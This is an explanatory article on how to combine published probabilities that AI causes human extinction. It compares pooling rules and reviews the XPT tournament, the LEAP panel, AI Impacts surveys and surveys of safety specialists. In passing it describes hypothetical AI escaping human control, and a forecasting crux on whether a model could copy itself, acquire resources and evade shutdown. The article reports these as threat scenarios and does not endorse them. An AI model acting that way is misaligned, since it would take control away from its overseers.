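# Combining AI extinction estimates from tournaments, surveys, forecasting teams and platforms

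## What it means to pool estimates that are already pooled

Several groups have published a probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, meaning the death of everyone or nearly everyone. Some ran forecasting tournaments, in which participants compete to give accurate probabilities. Others surveyed AI researchers, assembled small teams of experienced forecasters, or posted a question on a public website where anyone may enter a number. The worry is that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control or give somebody the means to kill on a vast scale. Nothing like this has happened before, so the published figures are judgements rather than frequencies calculated from past cases. They range from well under 1% to about 25%, but a reader who has to plan around the risk, or who just wants to know what informed people think, would like one number.

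Pooling means merging several probabilities into one by a stated rule. Pooling the published figures is awkward because they are already pools. A survey team, for example, collects its respondents' answers and reports one headline figure, usually the median or the mean. Anyone who then combines the headline figures into a meta-pool works without the individual answers behind them.

The median of several group medians can differ widely from the median of all the individual answers. Suppose nine respondents are split into three groups. The first group answers 1%, 2% and 30%, the second 1%, 3% and 40%, and the third 20%, 25% and 30%. The group medians are 2%, 3% and 25%, and the median of those is 3%, but the median of all nine answers is 20%. Means avoid this problem when the groups are the same size. Here, the mean of the three group means and the mean of all nine answers are both 16.9%. But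 someone pooling published estimates can't recover the mean from a source that reports only its median, and the two can be far apart. Five people who answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% have a median of 5% and a mean of 13.2%. Someone who took the median from one organisation and the mean from another could therefore find a large disagreement between two groups that gave identical answers.

### Three rules

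Suppose three sources report 1%, 10% and 40%. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

which gives 17%. The median is the middle figure once they stand in order (or the average of the two middle figures, if their number is even), so 10%. The third rule, the geometric mean of odds, takes more steps. It turns each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back:

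$$o_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad \bar{o} = (o_1 \times o_2 \times \dots \times o_n)^{1/n}, \qquad \text{pool} = \frac{\bar{o}}{1+\bar{o}}$$

The three odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 2/3. Their product is about 0.00075, and the cube root of that is 0.091, which converts to a probability of 0.091/1.091, or 8.3%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (−4.60, −2.20 and −0.41, with a mean of −2.40) and exponentiating the mean gives the same odds, so people also call the rule "averaging log odds". Statisticians call it geometric or logarithmic pooling.

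Pooling the odds avoids a rescaling step that pooling the probabilities would require. The geometric mean of the three probabilities of extinction is 7.4%, and that of the three probabilities of survival is 81.2%, which add up to 88.5% instead of 100%. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling* that a geometric mean needs rescaling before it is a probability. Dividing 7.4% by 88.5% gives 8.3%, the same result as pooling the odds.

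How much the choice of rule matters depends almost entirely on the inputs:

| Inputs | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 50% | 40% | 40% | 39.7% |
| 1%, 10%, 40% | 17% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 4.0% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 0%, 10%, 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 0% |
| 1%, 10%, 80% | 30.3% | 10% | 14.2% |

The choice of pooling rule matters little when the estimates are close together in the middle of the range. It matters much more when they span orders of magnitude, because the arithmetic mean depends on the differences between estimates and the geometric mean on their ratios. The difference between 0.1% and 0.01% is only 0.09 percentage points, but their ratio is the same as that between 10% and 1%. For two small probabilities, one of them *r* times the other, the arithmetic mean is roughly (1+*r*)/(2√*r*)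 times the geometric mean. That factor is 1.7 for estimates a factor of ten apart, 5 for a factor of a hundred and 16 for a factor of a thousand. The highest estimate also sets a minimum for the arithmetic mean. If one of three estimates is 40%, their mean can't be below 13.3%, whatever the other two are.

### What a zero does

The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together, so a single respondent who answers 0% fixes the result at 0%, however many others disagree. An answer of 100% fixes it at 100% in the same way, and if one respondent answers 0% and another 100%, the formula becomes 0/0 and has no value, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) note in *Every pooling rule has its world*.

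This veto is sometimes right. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who start from the same probabilities for two tosses of a coin. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Each then gives zero probability to the sequences they have ruled out, so the geometric pool puts all its probability on heads-tails, which is what happened. The arithmetic mean gives a third each to heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-tails, even though one observer has ruled out heads-heads and the other has ruled out tails-tails.

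No respondent who answers zero on AI extinction has made an observation that rules the event out. More likely the person means "too small to bother with", or has rounded. The usual fix is to replace zeros with a small floor, but the result then depends heavily on the floor chosen. In the table, a floor of 0.1% gives a pool of 4.0%, a floor of 0.01% gives 1.9%, and a floor of one in a million, the bound that Tammet and colleagues put on pooled values in their simulations, gives 0.4%. Dropping the zeros is no better, since it removes the most sceptical respondents and keeps the most alarmed. The problem arises mostly when pooling individual answers. A headline figure that is itself a median stays above zero as long as more than half the respondents give answers above zero. A meta-pool of such medians can use the geometric rule without a floor, although taking the median is itself a way of handling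 the zeros.

### Geometric or arithmetic

There is a modest case for using the median. Zeros, typing errors and estimates from cranks have little effect on it, but it also doesn't reflect how far the other estimates lie from the middle. The main dispute is over which of the two means to use.

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds argue that the arithmetic mean discards information that an extreme estimate may contain. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%. It would still be about 5% if the second expert had said one in a trillion, even though someone who sincerely reports a probability that low must have strong grounds for it.

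A forum post with the opposite thesis, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, replies that extreme figures need not come from better evidence, and that one unreliable source can shift an average of log odds by any amount but an average of probabilities only by a limited amount. Two examples from the comments show that the numbers alone reveal little about which average to trust. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. In the second, ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus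 behind COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same as in the lottery example, but here the outlier is the one to believe.

A more formal argument concerns new evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that a discovery doubles the odds of extinction. We can update each of the three estimates and then pool them, or pool them first and update the result. With the geometric mean of odds, the pooled estimate rises from 8.3% to 15.4% either way, because doubling the odds adds the same amount to each logarithm and so to their average. The arithmetic mean gives 25.8% if we update first and 29.1% if we pool first. Getting the same answer in either order is called external Bayesianity, and it makes the group behave like one consistent reasoner. The argument is weaker than it looks, because if the three experts had expected the discovery to different degrees, its arrival should also change how much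 we trust each of them, and a pool that keeps treating them alike leaves that information out.

Commenters under *Average probabilities, not log odds* report that on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, both the median and the average of log odds beat the average of probabilities on yes-or-no questions. Tammet and colleagues cite tournament studies in which scores improved further when analysts pushed the averaged log odds away from 50%, which is called extremizing. This suggests that averaging log odds does well partly because it usually gives a more extreme answer than averaging probabilities, which helps when forecasters are too timid. However, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) prefers averaging log odds on one set of questions for empirical reasons only, and finds no consistent gain over the ordinary mean. Nobody will ever score a forecast of human extinction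 against the event, so this evidence comes from rather different questions.

The case for the arithmetic mean rests on a law of probability. If the world may be in one of several states, the overall chance of an event is the chance of it in each state, weighted by how likely that state is:

$$P(E) = \sum_i P(\text{world}_i)\, P(E \mid \text{world}_i)$$

Tammet and colleagues illustrate this with an ambiguous claim about "Cambridge", which has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and 80% if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the probability is 55%, and no argument about forecasting records can change that. The same reasoning applies to the three sources. If the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 40%, then the overall risk is 17%, and anyone who sold insurance at 8.3% would lose money on average.

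*Average probabilities, not log odds* also objects that averaging log odds can give inconsistent probabilities. Three experts consider three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. One can rescale the figures to a third each, but then the pooled probability of the first event depends on whether anybody asked about the other two. This is a realistic concern for extinction estimates, since one source might ask about AI alone and another might offer a list of possible causes.

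The choice of mean depends on what a headline figure represents. If it is the risk in one possible world, the arithmetic mean is appropriate. Most published estimates do not fit that description very well, because a respondent who says 10% has presumably already allowed for the chance that the optimists are right and the chance that the pessimists are. If the figure is an all-things-considered opinion, a noisy signal of something all the sources are trying to estimate, the geometric mean fits better. But the arithmetic mean is also appropriate if a reader thinks that one source is about right and the rest add nothing, without knowing which one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* relies on exactly this case.

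Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, reach a similar conclusion on theoretical grounds. They hold that linear pooling, which with equal weights is the arithmetic mean, can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth. For that purpose they favour geometric pooling when people have the same information, and multiplying the probabilities when each has information of their own. The reason for multiplying is that an average cannot fall outside the range of its inputs, while the right answer sometimes does when people have separate evidence. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely beforehand. Two experts each see a different toss, and both see heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The arithmetic and geometric means are both 2/3, but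 someone who knew of both tosses would say 3/4.

AI extinction estimates lie in the range where the choice of pooling rule matters in practice. Tammet and colleagues measure the effect of a wrong rule as the extra penalty under a logarithmic score, in bits per forecast. In their simulation of the Cambridge situation, the geometric pool's penalty is only 0.002 bits higher than the correct average's. With inputs of 1%, 10% and 40%, and 17% as the right answer, quoting 8.3% adds a penalty of 0.056 bits, nearly thirty times as much.

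### The choices a meta-pool adds

All of that would apply to a single panel of experts, but a meta-pool requires further choices before the pooling rule is applied. Somebody has to decide which sources to admit, and with so few inputs, each one can change the result considerably. In the example, adding a fourth source at 1% lowers the median from 10% to 5.5%, while adding one at 40% instead raises it to 25%. The sources also have to answer the same question, so their estimates need to be reconciled if one asks about extinction by a fixed year and another about any permanent catastrophe at any time. The same person may have taken part in two of them, or different people may have relied on the same few arguments, so that five figures carry the information of two or three. The last choice is how to weight the sources. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026)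 gives formulas in which a source's weight multiplies its probability in the arithmetic mean and becomes an exponent in the geometric mean. With either mean, the weights can make a survey of thousands count for as much as a team of a dozen, or for far more.

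## Tournaments and expert panels

Many early estimates of the risk of AI extinction came from single authors, such as the philosopher Toby Ord, or from polls in which people at a conference quickly wrote down a number. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) took longer, running from June to October 2022. Its organisers, who work together as the Forecasting Research Institute, had specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate change debate with superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who forecast unusually accurately in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions whose answers were known within a year or two.

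To find specialists, the organisers wrote to university laboratories, companies and think tanks and asked colleagues to pass the invitation on. They also posted a public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about such risks. About 500 people applied. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, one of the organisers, calls the resulting group "in many ways a convenience sample" because its members were willing to give the project four months. According to a passage of the full report, quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters.

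Accounts of the tournament disagree about its size. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives 170 participants, half superforecasters and half experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 169, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But the same write-up records answers on AI from 88 superforecasters, so the two numbers were evidently swapped, and the correct split is 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Most of the experts worked in fields other than AI. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction comes from 29 people.

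### Stages and rewards

Participants first gave their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and in the fourth each team looked at the other teams' conclusions. Participants explained their numbers in writing at every stage, and by the end they had written more than five million words on 59 questions.

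Team members voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the organisers gave the winners cash prizes. The institute also set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would settle by 2024 or 2030. It couldn't reward accuracy this way on questions about 2100, so for the long-run questions it used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicts what superforecasters and experts will answer and earns more for coming close. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for this method, which lets researchers measure how well forecasters predict one another's judgements even when the event is decades away.

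Some evidence suggests that rewarding people for predicting others' forecasts makes them more careful. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions. A third simply answered, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. However, the XPT's headline figures come mainly from a separate, unrewarded question about each participant's own belief. Hadshar lists incentives among the features that set the XPT apart from ordinary surveys, but they affected these figures only indirectly, by making people think about the other group's views.

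### The answers for 2100

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Extinction included a fall in world population to below 5,000. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Both groups gave much lower figures for 2030 and 2050. The XPT figures of 1% and 6%, sometimes cited in discussions of AI, are for extinction from any cause.

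The experts and superforecasters gave almost the same chance of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes, about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about everything. For these risks, the geological record offers some guide to frequency. The gap on AI persisted even when participants were told to assume that advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if, by 2070, cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had transformed the world as profoundly. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% among those who took the survey, and the AI experts' was 6%, up from 2%. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' therefore fell from about nine to six. This comparison is loose because the follow-up question neither defined extinction nor specified AI as its cause.

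Months of debate changed the forecasts little. At the first stage, the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. By the end, the gap had fallen from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the experts' median had gone from twelve times the superforecasters' to eight times. Attrition may explain part of this change, because 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts left first, the experts' median would fall even if nobody changed their mind. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, says that some were excellent and others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

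In the journal version of the study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. This would be surprising if the participants were ideal reasoners weighing the same evidence. They suggest that people may instead look for confirmation of their views when there is no risk that events will prove them wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everybody else was.

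The group medians, which differ by a factor of eight, also hide most of the disagreement. The individual answers are public, and among the 88 superforecasters the highest figure for AI extinction by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest figure above zero. Of the 29 AI experts, all but two gave answers between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty, and the other two were orders of magnitude lower. Some superforecasters answered exactly zero, so anyone pooling their individual answers by the geometric mean of odds would have to choose a floor to replace the zeros. The institute's medians avoid that choice.

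### Sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive format with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks both groups read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

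Participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. That term usually covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The organisers wanted to stay close to this meaning but struggled to write satisfactory criteria for it. Their definition was essentially extinction or the collapse of civilisation, so an AI takeover that left a large and prosperous human population alive would not have counted.

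The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, many participants did not credit the project's arguments for their change. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups still disagreed, since each could summarise the other's case well. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived, and it put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

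The participants also looked for cruxes, questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers should change people's minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics thought such a finding only about 1% likely, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of opponents.

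Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the sceptics gave this 90% and the concerned group 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population and very low wellbeing, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Forecasts that stop at 2100 therefore include much of the risk that the concerned group saw but hardly any of the sceptics' risk.

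The medians of 0.12% and 20% are awkward to include in a meta-pool. The organisers picked people from the two ends of the range, so the medians show how far apart two camps can remain after weeks of discussion, but not how many people belong to each. Their average, about 10%, depends almost entirely on the decision to recruit equal numbers from each side.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Of the industry members, 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also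 answer the surveys.

The ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, dealt with major risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents answered separately for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

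| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

LEAP has published no estimate for extinction. The worst event in its results is mass death, which could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for such a catastrophe was four times their median for extinction, and the superforecasters' was almost six times theirs. The 10% estimate for mass death therefore does not belong in a pool of extinction estimates without adjustment.

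The table also lacks an overall probability, which would depend on how likely each scenario is. The closest substitute for those likelihoods comes from LEAP's first wave, in 2025, when the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the world had come closest to rapid progress, and 28% to say slow. These are predicted vote shares, although the institute at first described them as probabilities and later corrected the wording. Treating them as probabilities anyway, and assuming a risk of 2% to 10% under middling progress, gives a chance of catastrophe by 2100 of between about 4% and 8%. This calculation is crude, but even its upper end is below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave for nearly the same event. Part of the reason may be that the XPT's experts volunteered for a tournament about existential risk, while LEAP's volunteered for a panel about AI in general.

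For superforecasters and the public, the wave's main published medians concern a much smaller event: AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance, experts 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts here, which suggests that their low XPT figures reflect doubts that AI will kill people on a vast scale rather than general confidence that it is safe.

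### Precise questions without an answer key

These projects put unusual effort into defining the event. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT's organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier discussions of AI "risk" had covered anything from annoyance to extinction. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which used looser terms, reports that 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. LEAP's experts put the chance of mass death by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress. The two panels almost certainly had different sorts of catastrophe in mind.

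Good definitions don't make the answers accurate, and no one can check the answers against the event. The XPT's reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted others' answers, are probably a weak substitute. In both groups, the people who scored best gave lower estimates themselves. The top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

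The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on 38 resolved nearer-term questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so that record hasn't settled which group to trust either. It is also unclear whether people can express very small probabilities reliably, since a public sample that put AI extinction at 2% gave a figure many orders of magnitude lower when the wording changed. Karger declines to say which group deserves more trust. He suggests running any calculation that needs the risk with each group's figure, and being uncertain about a conclusion that holds at 3% but fails at 0.3%.

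## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

The XPT's median for AI experts came from 29 people who had months to think about the question. Surveys of AI researchers collect far more answers, but respondents spend perhaps a minute on each. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, runs the largest ones that ask about extinction. It emails people who have recently published at the main AI conferences, and ran its first survey in 2016, repeating it with small changes in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the two later waves together.

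In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people took part. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could find at the same two conferences, three others and a journal, and 2,778 took part. Authors from the original two conferences answered much like the rest, so adding the other venues doesn't seem to have changed the results.

Almost everyone in the 2023 wave answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that such machines would exist one day and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Each person then received one of three questions that mentioned extinction directly. All three also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment",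 in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Deadline | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | None | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
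| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

The means in the last three rows come from a preprint with the same title by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). Only the question in the bottom row has a deadline, so it is the closest match to the XPT's question about 2100, but it also has the fewest answers. Fewer than a quarter of the 2,778 researchers surveyed saw this question, though people often quote its result as the view of all of them. The right sample size for weighting this source is therefore 655.

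The mean on that question is almost three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Of all respondents, 41% answered 10% or more. If the rest averaged 2%, this group must have averaged about 32% to produce the overall mean of 14.4%.

The medians are less stable than the large sample suggests, because people tend to answer in round numbers. When the question was about AI advances in general, with no deadline, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% and the median was 5%. When it was about losing control of AI, 51% gave at least 10% and the median was 10%. A difference of four percentage points in the share of respondents was enough to double the headline figure. (The narrower event also came out as the likelier one, which is logically backwards.)

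The 2022 wave had the same medians as 2023 on the two questions they shared, but from only 149 and 162 answers. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the fourteen months between the last two surveys, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. The unchanged median is compatible with the earlier date, since a question without a deadline doesn't depend on when the machines arrive. But it's also possible that many people write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". A separate 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, with 524 participants, had a median of 2%.

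The journal article appeared in October 2025 and covers no wave after 2023, so its newest answers are now three years old.

### The researchers who did not reply

In 2023, 15% of the 18,459 people with working email addresses responded, compared with 17% in 2022. Such rates are normal for large surveys of experts, but people who care most about AI risk, or who are most annoyed by talk of it, could be overrepresented among those who replied. As precautions, the team described the topic in its invitations only as the future of AI progress and offered everyone $50, after a pilot in which paid invitations drew substantially more replies. Recipients could still have guessed more about the topic, because the emails linked to the earlier surveys.

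Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Most of these characteristics had no clear connection with people's answers, though women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed activists probably did not dominate the sample.

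This check can detect differences in jobs and citations but not in opinion, since nobody knows what the non-respondents would have answered. A fairly small difference in opinion would change the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. Raising it to 10% would take a larger gap, with about 53% of non-respondents giving 10% or more, compared with 38% of respondents. The published figures may be somewhat too high, because respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, and interest in the subject may also have made people more likely to open the email.

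### People who work on the risk

Surveys of people who work on AI risk give much higher figures. In May 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people. The recipients worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and research groups at Oxford and Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. The 44 who replied gave a median probability of 30%, and a mean of about 40%, that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. For the same loss resulting from too little technical safety research, the median was 20% and the mean about 30%.

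Neither question had a deadline or was about extinction. A future would count if billions of people lived comfortably but humanity achieved only a small part of what it could have.

The average also depended on who replied. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a mean of 80% on the question about AI systems going against their deployers' wishes, compared with 28% for the 22 who named another employer. Leaving out the five MIRI respondents lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%.

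Another survey from around the same time drew 75 replies from an overlapping set of organisations. It asked about existential catastrophe due to AI, including catastrophes from deliberate misuse, so the event was if anything broader, but the median was 10% and the mean 23%. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. The format may also have mattered, because respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. The two surveys' medians differ by a factor of three, about the same as the ratio between AI Impacts' mean and median on the 100-year question, even though both surveys sampled a small community in which many people know each other.

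The most recent specialist figure comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026, attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the AI researchers' median.

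The question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would count too. Respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as we know them were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Extinction caused by AI is only one way the event could happen, so a respondent who answers consistently can't give it a higher probability than the event as a whole. The group's median for AI extinction by 2100 therefore can't be above 25%, and it may be far lower.

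The XPT included some people from a similar background. Grace and colleagues note that its 15 general experts on existential risk gave a median of 4.75% for AI extinction by 2100, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9% to 14%. The Summit's broader question probably explains part of the difference from 25%, but the samples also differed in that the XPT experts volunteered for the tournament, while the Summit participants were invited to a meeting of leaders in the field.

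### Who chooses the field, and who declines to answer

People who think AI is more likely to kill everyone are also more likely to spend their careers trying to prevent it. This alone can produce a large gap between the estimates of safety specialists and those of other researchers. Suppose 1,000 researchers all have the same information, and 400 put the risk at 1%, 400 at 5%, 150 at 20% and 50 at 50%. Their median estimate is 5% and their mean is 7.9%. If each person's chance of moving into safety work is proportional to their estimate, the median among those who move is 20% and the mean is about 25%.

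Specialists may know more, and Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts explored this by asking how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety. According to The Right Questions' *The Builders Are Racing Blind* (2026), only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Yet 78% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field found that the experts fell roughly into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The experts who were least concerned were the least familiar with the safety concepts.

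Sceptics may be less worried because they don't know the arguments, or they may have stopped reading about the subject because they found it unconvincing. A survey taken at a single moment can't separate the two explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's project with sceptics and concerned participants is better evidence on this point, because the sceptics studied the arguments for weeks and hardly changed their estimates. But most of these sceptics were superforecasters, and AI researchers might react differently.

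Sceptics are also more likely to drop out before anyone records their views. A researcher who regards AI extinction as science fiction, or who thinks no meaningful probability exists, has little reason to answer a survey about it. In the AI Impacts survey, over 90% of those who saw a given question answered it, but 492 people opened the 2023 survey without answering anything, and far more ignored the email. Sceptics drop out even earlier from specialist meetings. One commenter on the Summit results observed that people who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect human-level systems soon tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

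Another critic of the Summit survey thought the organisers had invited people mostly from one intellectual circle, which covered perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and had then shown them memos by its most prominent members. One organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards that circle but thought many had answered before reading the memos.

Career choice and the silence of sceptics both push the published figures up, but reluctance to state high estimates pushes them down somewhat. In the discussion of the 2021 survey, one participant said they gave lower probabilities than usual when talking to people who might be put off by high ones, and felt uneasy about writing down their true estimate even in a survey that was probably anonymous. This reluctance would affect signed public statements most.

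### Worry, policy and probability

Some surveys of researchers don't produce a probability. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "our survey suggests not". This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about something that is already happening. In AI Impacts' 2023 wave, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any of the other ten scenarios listed. The UCL team says that the value of its answers does not lie in their predictive power.

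*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 wave, 35% said that slower progress over the following five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the questions differed and the respondents probably did too. Neither percentage can go into a pool of extinction estimates. One researcher might want a slowdown because of a 1% risk of extinction, while another who puts the risk at 20% might oppose it because they believe a less careful country would take the lead.

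### Many answers, little evidence of skill

Surveys with numerical answers are good at measuring what a particular group thinks. On AI Impacts' 100-year question, 41% of the 655 people who answered gave at least 10%. As an estimate for all respondents to the survey, that 41% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The Summit's mean would have a margin of about six points if its 59 respondents were a random sample of some larger group, but it's hard to say which group that would be. AI Impacts surveyed a clearly defined group, people who had published at six named venues.

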